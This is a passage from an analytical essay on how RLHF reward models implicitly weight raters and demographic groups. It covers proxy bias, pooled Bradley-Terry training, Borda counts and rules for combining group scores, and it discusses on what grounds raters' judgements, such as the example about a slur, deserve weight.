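The October 2026 study by Demir and colleagues directly tests whether scores stay the same when the group mentioned in the prompt changes. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a black or white person, or a woman or man, and kept those where the difference shouldn't affect the answer. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a Skywork reward model scored each response under both versions of its prompt. Demir and colleagues analysed only responses without words that would have to change with the person's race or gender, so the same text could be scored under both versions.

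The same response scored 0.243 points higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person, and 0.236 higher when it mentioned a man. The white version got the higher score in 69.0 per cent of comparisons and the male version in 73.8 per cent. Most of this shift is the same for every response, so it cancels in training. But a response still gets a bonus of about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender when it is scored under the prompt it was written for, which trains an AI system to write differently for different people.

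Demir and colleagues tried to correct this by rewriting the responses for one group to refer to the other. They then scored both sets under the same prompt and penalised any difference in average score. This and their other remedies slowed the growth of bias during training but did not prevent it.

The test concerns people mentioned in prompts rather than raters, but it needs no personal data, since anyone can change "woman" to "man" in a sentence. Designers could similarly switch a rater's survey answer from no to yes and measure how the score changes, but that would capture the answer's whole effect, such as the 25 points for abuse. To separate out the 5 points of proxy effect, they need to know which group the raters belong to.

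### The case for collecting excluded data, and against

Audits for proxies also require data on the protected attribute. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes the audit described earlier, in which insurers compare the weight on a suspected proxy with and without the protected attribute in the model. Another audit trains a classifier to guess the protected attribute from the permitted ones, but accurate guesses show only that a proxy is possible. A designer who never asks raters about religion can't use it deliberately, but also can't check whether the model has reconstructed it.

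Prince and Schwarcz offer mortgage lending as a precedent for collecting such data. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most US lenders to publish the race, gender and income of applicants along with details of their loans. Researchers have used these records to identify practices that harm protected groups, including redlining. Reward models are arguably an easier case, because the method of Pope and Sydnor needs the excluded attribute only during training. Designers could ask paid raters for this attribute, and users would never have to reveal theirs.

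The most obvious objection to collecting this data is privacy, and it is strongest when privacy was the reason for excluding the attribute. Prince and Schwarcz add that a company that measures how well a forbidden trait predicts outcomes may be tempted to use it. Explicitly sorting people by group can also be demeaning in a way that a hidden proxy is not, and the law may restrict it. A mortgage lender has a clear motive to misuse what it learns, while a company that trains a chatbot has less to gain from treating religious raters badly. A leaked file of raters' religions would still harm them just as much.

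*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) considers an intermediate case, where the attribute is available only in a form that protects privacy. Randomised response is a simple way to create such data. Each rater reports their true group with 80 per cent probability and the other group otherwise, so no single report is conclusive. In the flagging example, the 30-point difference between the true groups would shrink to 18 points between the reported groups. Designers who know the 80 per cent figure can divide 18 by 0.6 to recover the 30. But the randomisation adds noise, so they need more raters, and estimates for small groups are again the least reliable.

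### When the aim was to hear a minority

If the comment in the flagging example is an insult aimed at the first group, that group's 60 per cent is arguably the number that matters most. The blind model predicts an average of 48.8 per cent for the group's members, because the proxy effect carries some of their disagreement into the scores. Averaging the group out removes that effect and lowers the prediction to 45 per cent, which is further from what they actually think.

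How well averaging works depends partly on why the groups disagree. If the first group flags the comment more often because more of its members have been abused, a model can keep that experience as an input and average out the rest of the difference. If group membership itself matters, no permitted attribute will fully replace it. Prince and Schwarcz report a related caution from Altenburger and Ho that averaging may be unsuitable where a disparity comes from bias in the data. For example, if the second group's raters fail to recognise the insult, averaging their ratings with the first group's preserves half of the error.

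Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts by whether demographics should change the answer. They judged that the answer should stay the same in 1,737 pairs and differ in 379, and that either was acceptable in 466. Designers could adapt this approach to raters, for example by removing group effects from ratings of cooking instructions and keeping them for ratings of insults. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are contestable moral judgements.

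Even where a group's view should count, a proxy is a poor way to include it. The blind model predicts wrongly for the 30 members of the second group who answered yes to the survey question, and it predicts only 37 per cent for the 20 members of the first group who answered no. A model that explicitly used group membership would predict 60 per cent for everyone in the first group and 30 per cent for everyone in the second.

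## How a reward model weights people without being told to

A reward model that receives no rater attributes treats every vote alike, but it still gives some people more influence than others. Part of the difference comes from who rates and how often, and the rest comes from the loss function, the formula that training minimises to fit scores to votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences, which developers often adopt without examining them as moral choices.

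### An output with 51 per cent approval

Suppose raters compare an output with a plain alternative that everyone values at 0. Of these raters, 70 per cent value the output at +1 and 30 per cent value it at −5. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a rater in the first group chooses the output 73.1 per cent of the time, and a rater in the second group chooses it 0.7 per cent of the time. The output's share of all votes is

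0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.514

A pooled model, fitted to everyone's votes together, therefore scores the output about 0.055 points above the alternative, and training makes the AI system more likely to write it. But the output's average value to the raters is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8. A weighted average would match the pooled score only if the first group had about 84 per cent of the weight instead of 70. Pooling has in effect cut the second group's weight from 30 to about 16 per cent, without anyone choosing to do so.

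The example is adapted from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), which shows that if the minority values the output at −M, the average value is negative unless the majority's share exceeds M / (1 + M). When M is 5, that threshold is 83 per cent, but the pooled score turns positive once the majority's share reaches 68 per cent. A stronger objection from the minority barely changes the vote. If the minority values the output at −50, the average value falls to −14.3, but the output still wins 51.2 per cent of the votes.

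Collecting more votes wouldn't reveal the problem, because raters who all valued the output at +0.055 would produce the same 51.4 per cent. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that even unlimited anonymous comparisons can't always show which reply has the higher average value. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to any model in which the chance of choosing a reply varies continuously with its value.

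### Whom designers recruit, and how much each person rates

If the first group made up 65 per cent of raters instead of 70, the output would win 48 per cent of the votes, and the pooled model would score it below the alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which skewed recruitment does harm. A company builds a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, and asks its customers whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

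The number of labels per person matters too. Suppose the designers recruit the right 70–30 mix of raters, but those in the first group label ten comparisons each and those in the second label twelve. The second group now supplies 34 per cent of the votes, and the output's share falls to 48.5 per cent, so most votes now favour the other output.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, proved a more general result. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of features of the text, and that the deployed system receives the same mix of prompts as in training. Pooled training then has the same average effect on each person as a lottery that draws one rater for each prompt and copies that rater's choice. A rater's chance of being drawn equals their share of the labels on that prompt.

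A person's share of the labels acts as a weight, which can vary by topic. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that the usual RLHF process doesn't guarantee which raters judge which outputs. In PRISM, for example, participants chose what to discuss, so the people who raised religion also supplied the ratings on it.

The lottery gives the second group the outcome it prefers nearly half the time, which makes pooled training look somewhat more favorable to that group than it is. Stronger training towards high scores would produce that outcome less often.

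Designers who know which labels came from the same person can correct for unequal label counts, but not for the absence of people who never signed up. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculates one of its statistics in two ways, first counting every comparison equally and then every annotator equally. The results differed by less than one point in each category, so prolific annotators had little effect there, though the analysis covered only 44 cases.

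### How the loss function discounts strong preferences

Aouad and colleagues derived a formula for the weight that pooled training gives each rater:

pooled preferences ∝ average over raters of w_i β_i

w_i = average over pairs of P_i (1 − P_i)

Here β_i lists how much rater i values each feature of a text, and P_i is the chance that the rater picks the first reply in a pair. The product P_i(1 − P_i) is 0.25 for a rater who is equally likely to pick either reply and close to zero for one who is almost certain to pick a particular reply. Raters with strong, consistent preferences therefore get a lower weight. The formula is exact only if the differences between replies follow a normal distribution.

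If the gap in value between two replies typically has a standard deviation of 1 for one rater, and a second rater's preferences are five times as strong, their weights are about 0.21 and 0.075. Multiplying each weight by the strength of that rater's preferences gives the second rater 1.8 times the influence of the first, not five times.

Under pooled training, a very strong objection still counts, though hardly more than a fairly strong one, as the comparison of −5 and −50 showed. The weight shrinks towards zero as preferences grow stronger, but it multiplies an ever larger β, and the product levels off at just under twice the first rater's influence. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that pooled training ignores the people who care most strongly.

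To see how often this changes the result, Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people using detailed survey responses from real people. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one reply to another, across 43,834 pairs. The pooled model ranked about 12 per cent of pairs differently from the population's average preference. Their sign estimator reduced this to 8 per cent by fitting only which reply wins each vote, not the size of the majority. In theory, it works if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. It would not help with the 70/30 example, where the objections are all on one side and most votes still favour the output.

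That example may also be unusual. Wojtowicz and colleagues examined real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, and generally did not find a small group with very strong preferences opposing a majority with weak ones. Choosing what a randomly drawn person preferred lost only a limited part of the best achievable average value. But on Community Alignment, the dataset of chatbot replies, a model trained on pooled data still served some of the 2,387 annotators worse than choosing between replies at random would have.

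### Why the other replies matter

With two replies, the pooled model favours whichever gets more votes. With three or more, it ranks them by what voting theorists call the Borda count:

Borda count of a reply = its average share of votes against the other replies

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for a sufficiently flexible reward model with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. The result means a reply's rank depends partly on which other replies the raters happened to see.

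Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally large types of rater and three replies.

| Reply | Value to type A | Value to type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second reply has the highest average, and it also has the highest Borda count when the third reply makes up 2 per cent of the replies that raters see. At 4 per cent, the first reply has the highest count. The first reply beats the third in 57 per cent of votes, while the second beats it in only 52 per cent, so extra comparisons with the third reply help the first reply relative to the second. A developer can therefore shift influence from type B to type A by changing the mix of sampled replies, even if the raters stay the same.

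The Borda count can also favour a reply that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, a third of raters strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries win narrowly, although long and short ones both have a higher average value.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the pooled model as serving a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's votes. They calculated how much value real users can lose in the worst case. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, and people choose a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time. If each person supplies only one comparison, then for some populations no method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best achievable average value. Standard RLHF can do even worse, especially when training also keeps the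 system close to its earlier behaviour. These limits apply to populations chosen to be difficult, so they don't show how much value a typical system loses.

### Combining two groups' scores

A reward model conditioned on group fits each group's votes separately, so it can recover both the +1 and the −5. If the AI system must treat everyone alike, someone now has to combine the two values, and the verdict depends on the method they use.

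| Method | Calculation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Average by headcount | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 | −0.8 |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 | −2 |
| Rescale both groups to equal strength, then average by headcount | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 | +0.4 |
| Give the first group 85 per cent of the weight | 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 | +0.1 |

Without rescaling, the verdict changes when the first group's weight passes five sixths. Since that group makes up 70 per cent of raters, each of its members would have to count more than 2.1 times as much as a member of the second group. The pooled model's score implies a rule close to this, which few designers would defend openly.

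But the −5 is hard to estimate. About half of 100-vote samples from the second group would contain no votes for the output, and the Bradley-Terry formula then has no finite best-fitting score. Designers can keep scores finite by pulling estimates towards zero, but this weakens a group's objection most when the group has few votes. Conditioning can therefore bring back some of the discount it was meant to remove.

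### Whether a point means the same for everyone

Averaging by headcount assumes that the second group's −5 is five times as bad as the first group's +1 is good. Aouad and colleagues justify adding up people's utilities, the numbers that represent how much they value each outcome, with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If individuals and society both choose consistently between gambles, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a sum of individual utilities.

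The theorem doesn't provide a common scale for different people's utilities, though. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices between gambles, but it does change the sum across people. Even treating people symmetrically therefore requires a way to compare one person's units with another's.

Points in the Bradley-Terry model measure how consistently raters choose, not how much they care. A gap of 1 point always means a 73 per cent chance of choosing the higher-scoring reply. A British rater might choose "colour" over "color" 99.3 per cent of the time, a gap of 5 points, without caring much about it. A bereaved rater might waver between two replies about grief and care a great deal which one is right. We therefore can't tell from the votes alone how much the second group cares about the reply it scores at −5.

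Asking people directly how strongly they feel doesn't solve the problem either. *PEBS* (2026) notes that annotators use a 0–100 rating scale differently, so a model fitted to their pooled ratings describes an average rater who matches no actual person. Raters also have a reason to exaggerate if strong feelings earn more influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that holding a vote on each prompt and counting only which side each person takes removes this incentive.

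In the Pell Grant example, a reward model that ignored strength of feeling altogether would treat a wealthy student's slight annoyance as equal to a poor student's need for money. Siththaranjan and colleagues recognize this problem, but they also note that a system catering to the most extreme preferences in a population could do a lot of harm. It seems reasonable to use strength of feeling when there is independent evidence of what is at stake, such as the cost of college, and to be suspicious of it when the only evidence is how consistently people vote.

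### Whose opinions existing reward models favour

*Reward Model Perspectives* looked for unequal influence in seven open reward models. The main test used 493 questions from US opinion surveys, with answers from people in 60 demographic groups. For each question, the researchers converted a model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, then measured how close these were to the percentage of each group that chose each answer.

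The models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The correlation between the models' rankings of the groups averaged 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizenship.

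The audit compared finished models with survey answers, so it doesn't show that low-income Southerners had extra weight in training. It can't separate the effect of the raters from that of the original language model or the loss function. The measure might also explain part of the pattern. A reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score looks like a population with evenly divided opinions, so it would be closest to groups whose members disagree and furthest from groups with strong shared views, such as people at the political extremes.

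The researchers then tried to steer the models towards particular groups by adding text before each question. The text was a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the demographic attribute with its answer. The effect sizes were small, between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the target group better without the extra text. In a separate test, two of the five models became more likely to reward stereotyped statements.

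This is good evidence that describing a group in the prompt does not correct a pooled model's hidden weights. It is much weaker evidence against conditioning in general, because these models were not trained on ratings paired with descriptions of the raters. The models are also old by now, since *Reward Model Perspectives* relies mostly on data from the third quarter of 2024.

### Training on one group's feedback

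A more direct way to measure a group's influence is to change only who gives the feedback. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five responses to prompts about gender. Raters disagreed about the same response in 85 per cent of cases. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train separate versions of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

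| Feedback from | Compared with | Trait of the trained models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters | Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

These differences amount to 3 to 5 percentage points, so the choice of group has a real but modest effect. It is less clear whether feedback from liberal or white raters produces more emotionally aware models, as the table suggests, because GPT-4o-mini did the scoring. It agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but its scores aren't neutral either. Conservative and Black participants had given the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness, so they might have ranked the trained models differently. Occhipinti and colleagues also found that language models' ratings of texts are closest to those of white and college-educated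 people, which is a further reason for doubt.

How the researchers handled disagreement between raters affected toxicity more than whose feedback they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote on each response and 0.039 for using only responses on which all raters agreed. The 0.084 gap between the first two is more than twice the gap between using women's feedback and using men's.

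Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement contains useful information. Keeping every rating also provides about three times as many training examples as a majority vote, which could explain some of the benefit. But averaging the ratings for each response reduced toxicity by 0.229 while providing no more examples than keeping one rating per response, so the extra data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A majority vote gives the losing side no weight before training begins, so using one is a decision about whose judgement counts, although many developers would also regard it as cleaning the data.

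### When conditioning exposes the weights

Conditioning on a rater attribute exposes the weights if the attribute separates the people who disagree and the designers report each group's score and the rule for combining the scores. In the 70/30 example, anyone could then see the two groups' scores, +1 and −5, and how they were combined. Critics could object to the rule, and designers could try [rules that set the weights deliberately].

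Conditioning on an attribute that only partly separates the groups may not fix the problem. Suppose the designers condition on the answer to a survey question instead of group membership, and 80 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second answer yes. The model learns a score of +0.54 for people who say yes and −0.86 for people who say no. The headcount average is 0.65 × 0.54 − 0.35 × 0.86 = +0.05, so the output wins again. Members of both groups give each answer, and the loss function still discounts the strong objections among the people who give it.

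Fixing one of the two problems with rater attributes can therefore make the other worse. An attribute that tracked the group perfectly would recover the +1 and the −5, but it would also be a perfect proxy for the group. Removing all information about the group would eliminate the proxy but bring back the pooled score of 0.055, which hides the 84 per cent.

Designers can detect some hidden weighting without demographic data. Shirali and colleagues estimate how much raters differ, and partly correct the pooled result, using only pairs of comparisons by the same person. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested this on Anthropic's early dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text of the replies explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for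 helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. Designers can use a wide range to identify replies for which the weights matter, but not to identify which people are losing out.

Conditioning hides the weights when a developer combines scores out of public view. If the developer averages the scores of thousands of hard-to-interpret rater vectors, for example, each person's weight depends on who signed up. Personal scores avoid this averaging, except in the default for strangers. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights concentrate power in whoever sets them. They reply, correctly, that pooled training already sets weights through the choice of raters. But a developer who conditions on groups and publishes only the final score tells outsiders no more about the weights than pooled training does.

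## What gives a rater's judgement a claim to count

In the 70/30 example, pooled training cut the smaller group's weight from 30 to about 16 per cent. Those raters have a complaint only if someone owed them more weight. For example, an official wrongs a citizen by counting their vote at half its value, but an editor who rewrites a junior colleague's draft does the colleague no wrong. Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater might have, and what raters are owed depends on their role.

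### Extension, evidence and authority

On the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, so a designer who disagrees with a rater has no reason to defer. Coyne puts OpenAI's InstructGPT under this model because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences. They also screened raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent.

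On the evidence model, a rater may know something the designers don't. This could be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's view, such as whether a joke breaks its standards. Designers need knowledgeable raters to learn facts, but they usually need a representative sample, as in an opinion poll, to learn what a community thinks.

On the authority model, a rater's judgement counts because of who the rater is. Nobody gains authority over a company or its users just by taking a rating job. But Coyne argues that a group of raters could have some authority, like a small legislature, if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the company agreed to let them decide.

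Coyne works out what each model implies for choosing raters and combining their judgements. The implications for conditioning follow from the same reasoning.

| Model | Whom to choose | When to condition on an attribute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | To correct departures from the designers' view | More for raters who match the designers |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | When the attribute predicts accuracy | More for accurate raters |
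| Evidence about a community's views | Usually a representative sample | To correct an unbalanced sample or show how views differ | Each group's share of the community |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | When a fair rule of representation requires it | Equal, unless such a rule departs from equality |

Disagreement between raters suggests error if they are extending the designers' judgement or reporting a fact, but it is part of the result if they are representing a population. A company contradicts itself if it presents its raters as the public's representatives but removes those who disagree with it. Coyne warns that such a company can appear to pass responsibility for the system's behaviour to its raters while keeping control.

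Few raters today seem to meet the conditions for authority. InstructGPT's contractors were not a random sample of any public, and companies seldom explicitly agree to let raters decide. Even representative selection might not be enough. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares annotators to judges who interpret vague principles without anyone scrutinising their decisions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) would focus less on who trains an AI system and more on democratic oversight and on reasons that the people affected can contest. Most complaints about unequal weights therefore make more sense on behalf of the people a system affects than of its raters.

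### A slur under each model

Suppose a user asks for a birthday message to a friend from a minority group. Reply A uses a slur for that group as a term of endearment, and reply B leaves it out. Of 100 raters, 10 belong to the minority, and 8 of those 10 prefer B. Among the other 90, 36 prefer B and 54 prefer A, which they find warmer. A wins by 56 votes to 44.

On the extension model, the vote matters only as a guide to what the designers think. The 56 raters in the majority made a mistake if the designers want the system to avoid slurs, and the 8 in the minority made a mistake if the designers don't mind the slur. In the second case, raters who regularly object to slurs may also fail the agreement test and be removed from the pool. Those people have no complaint as raters, although the friend who receives the message may have a serious complaint against the designers.

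If the ratings are evidence about whether the message would hurt the friend, accuracy matters. For raters who err independently, the best weight is

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the chance that the rater is right. Suppose minority raters are right 70 per cent of the time and the others 55 per cent. Their weights are 0.85 and 0.20, so one minority rater counts as much as about four others. The minority raters favour B by 6 votes, which are worth 5.1, and the others favour A by 18 votes, which are worth 3.6, so B wins. If the other raters are right 60 per cent of the time, their 18 votes are worth 7.3 and A wins. But outsiders who don't know a word's history will tend to make the same mistake, so their votes are not independent and the formula gives them too much weight.

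Coyne recommends treating ratings of offensiveness as evidence about community standards. This leaves open which community's standards count. In the whole population, 44 per cent prefer to avoid the slur, compared with 80 per cent of the minority, so a designer's choice between these figures largely settles whether the slur counts as offensive.

Under the authority model, A wins if each rater has one vote. Coyne allows for weighting by group and notes that some people think minorities should have influence even when they are too few to earn representation, but the model doesn't determine how much influence they should have.

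### Whether lived experience makes better evidence

People targeted by a slur often know who uses it and what tends to happen afterward. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the theory that a person's social position affects what they can know, to support the claim that outsiders often can't foresee how a decision will harm others. If that is right, designers need enough raters from each affected group to notice the harm, whatever the group's share of the population.

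In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing a slur that some members of their community have reclaimed to express solidarity or pride. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post if its author belonged to the community, and then if the author didn't. Chance and colleagues compared the share who would report a post with its score from Perspective API, an automated moderation tool. For posts containing the n-word, the share and the score differed by an average of 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not, so the tool in effect scored every author as an outsider. As *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) explains, the speaker's identity often determines whether a slur is harmful.

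The annotators also disagreed with one another, which is the best objection to treating membership as expertise. Their agreement on whether to report a post by a member of the community was between 0.17 and 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If each post had one right answer, half the posts deserved reporting, and annotators erred independently, agreement would equal (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that an annotator is right. Under these assumptions, p is about 71 per cent, far below the reliability of a gold standard.

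Chance and colleagues think there is often no single right answer, because people's histories with a word differ. One person took a post about a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. However, no outsiders judged the posts, so the study can't show that members know no more than outsiders.

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, compared raters with and without relevant experience. They asked 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate how harmful ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender were. Half met the recruitment criteria for relevant experience, for example because they had migrated. These people felt that the posts were more relevant to them than the other raters did, but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ detectably (p = 0.61).

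Some participants, both with and without the experience the recruiters had looked for, first talked to a chatbot about their own lives, and the chatbot turned the conversation into a short personal narrative. These participants gave an average harm rating of 3.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 for the rest, and disagreed more with one another. Those without the relevant experience often drew on something else. In the gender scenario, some cited class or where they grew up.

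Munir and colleagues conclude that experience affects ratings when something brings it to mind. But the participants who talked to the chatbot knew the study was about lived experience and may have exaggerated to suit it. Munir and colleagues cite the wider disagreement as evidence against this, but people exaggerating in different directions could also widen disagreement. The recruitment criteria were crude too, since for gender they put women and LGBTQ+ people in one group and heterosexual men in the other. The posts contained no slurs, so knowing a particular word had little chance to affect ratings.

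The argument from lived experience therefore supports conditioning on experience of the topic more than on group membership. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that having been a target of toxic content predicted ratings even among people with the same demographics. Few datasets record such experience. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed hate speech datasets and found that 78 reported no annotator demographics, 6 reported sexual orientation, and 7 reported prior experience with the subject, social media or online abuse. Simple majority rule settled disagreements in 48 of the datasets, and for many of them nobody can check whether the people a slur targets were outvoted.

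### Equal say for persons or for groups

If raters are owed a say because of who they are, it seems natural to give each of them the same say. Giving each group the same say is a different rule, because if the 10 minority raters together count as much as the other 90, each minority rater counts nine times as much as each of the others. B then gets 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 per cent and wins.

This result depends on how many groups the designers recognise. If they split the 90 into two age groups, each still 40 per cent in favour of B, there are three groups with equal weight and B gets 53 per cent. If they split the 90 into four, B gets 48 per cent and loses, although nobody has changed their mind. A person can also belong to several groups at once. Equality between persons doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to treat people, not groups, as the ones with claims.

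But when every rater has an equal vote, the same people can still lose every time. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them. The minority raters may win votes about tone or formatting, but those wins do little to make up for losing every vote about slurs.

Equal votes also ignore what is at stake for each person. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on AI alignment, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. In the example, B wins if each minority rater's claim is more than three times as strong as anyone else's. A difference that large seems plausible when the word targets some people and others are choosing between a warmer and a cooler message. The extra weight then belongs to the people with more at stake, and group membership is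 only a rough sign of who they are.

*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) gives a reason to look beyond the raters, which is that an AI system needs to be justified to everyone it affects. It argues that aligning systems simply with people's intentions, or with the aim of being helpful, honest and harmless, doesn't take this need seriously, and proposes aligning them with principles that come from a fair process. This builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true ones.

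On this view, the developer needs a principle that the friend who receives reply A could reasonably accept, such as "avoid slurs unless the user asks for them". A 56 to 44 vote does not by itself justify the reply to the friend, and the ratings are at most one input to the principle.

One candidate for a fair process is the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) found in five studies with 2,508 participants that people behind the veil more often chose principles for AI that put the worst-off first. Concern for fairness explained this choice better than political views or attitudes to risk did. Someone who didn't know whether they belonged to the minority might likewise vote to avoid the slur.

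Gabriel and Keeling's approach faces a difficulty because a fair process also needs participants and a way to settle their disagreements. People behind a veil of ignorance may still disagree, and someone then has to decide how much weight to give each person's view. Asking people to choose principles instead of rating replies makes this decision rarer and easier to inspect, but someone still has to make it. Giving each person an equal say is a sensible starting point in both cases, with exceptions where some people clearly have much more at stake.

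### Values people endorse and traits they didn't choose

Sorensen and colleagues prefer values to demographics because people can revise their values but not their birthplace. The argument draws on luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unfair when they result from circumstances people didn't choose.

People don't fully choose their values either, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Tomašev and colleagues cite research suggesting that growing up with scarcity favours conformity and security, while growing up with stability leaves more room for autonomy and self-expression. They also cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. If earlier AI systems helped form a rater's values, a reward model that learns from those values also passes on some of the influence of those systems' designers.

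This reply shows that choice is a matter of degree, but the argument can rest on endorsement instead. A woman who grew up in a religious family, and who still holds her faith after thinking about it, has a good claim to be treated as religious wherever the faith came from. But she hasn't endorsed a value profile that a language model inferred from her ratings and that she never saw. Several sets of values may explain the same ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues admit that the model may pick one arbitrarily. They suggest letting people edit their profiles or write their own. Without a step like this, the appeal to endorsement doesn't justify using the profile.

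Luck egalitarianism also has an awkward implication for weights. Many of its defenders hold people responsible for the consequences of their choices, including expensive tastes. On that view, someone outvoted because of a value they chose has a weaker complaint than someone the system serves badly because of their ethnicity. The theory may favour using values to describe what a person wants, but it makes unchosen traits more important for judging who has been treated unfairly.

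The minority raters in the example didn't choose to be the target of a slur. A profile in which they are described as "dislikes offensive language" would group them with outsiders who object to all swearing and leave out the reason the minority raters' objection is stronger.

### One rater as a sample of a group

Treating a rater as a sample of a group can erase the differences within that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared answers from 3,200 people with answers from four language models told to speak as members of 16 demographic groups. The models' answers varied less than the people's in nearly every comparison. GPT-4's 100 answers to the same question tended to cover only three of five possible positions.

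The models' answers were also sometimes closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to its members' own answers. When GPT-4 answered as a person with impaired vision, its response gave being unable to see images of crowds at the border as one reason for that person's views on immigration. Wang and colleagues did not find this problem in toxicity ratings, where personas made little difference.

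These were 2023 models that had not been trained on the participants' answers. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to last as long as models learn mainly to produce likely text, but they don't claim the same for models trained on data that link people's words to their identity. A reward model that conditions on rater attributes is trained on such data, so misportrayal is less of a worry, at least for groups with many raters.

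Flattening can still occur, because conditioning on a group label gives the whole group a single score for each reply. If 80 per cent of the minority prefer B, B scores about 1.4 points higher than A. With β = 5, the strong training described earlier, an AI system that uses the minority's score would write B 99.9 per cent of the time. It would almost never write A, the reply preferred by members who like to hear the word from friends.

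The mistake is to present a group's average as the view of each member. Using people as a sample isn't insulting in itself, as opinion polls show. Leaving out the group doesn't solve the problem, because a pooled score treats everybody as one group and would have the system write A. Designers can avoid the mistake by reporting the spread of opinion or by modelling individuals.

A more basic objection is that predicting what people would say cannot replace asking them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) contrasts proposals to simulate affected people's objections with the view of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wanted actual discussion with them. On Habermas's view, even a perfectly accurate score for the minority would not settle whether the slur is acceptable, because members of the minority could not question the score or change the terms of the choice.

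Tokenism is the related problem of making a few people speak for many. Suppose only 2 of the 100 raters belonged to the minority, and the designers gave each of them five times the usual weight to match the group's 10 per cent share of the population. If one of them changed their mind, the group's apparent support for B would move by 50 percentage points, compared with 10 if the group had ten raters.

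The work can also be unpleasant. Several of Munir and colleagues' participants disclosed discrimination or religious hostility, and the researchers say that developers should count this emotional labour as a burden on workers. One of Chance and colleagues' annotators was uncomfortable judging posts that also contained slurs or identifiers for groups the annotator didn't belong to. Unlike giving extra weight to the two people from the minority already there, recruiting more gives each of them less to read and less influence over the group's score.

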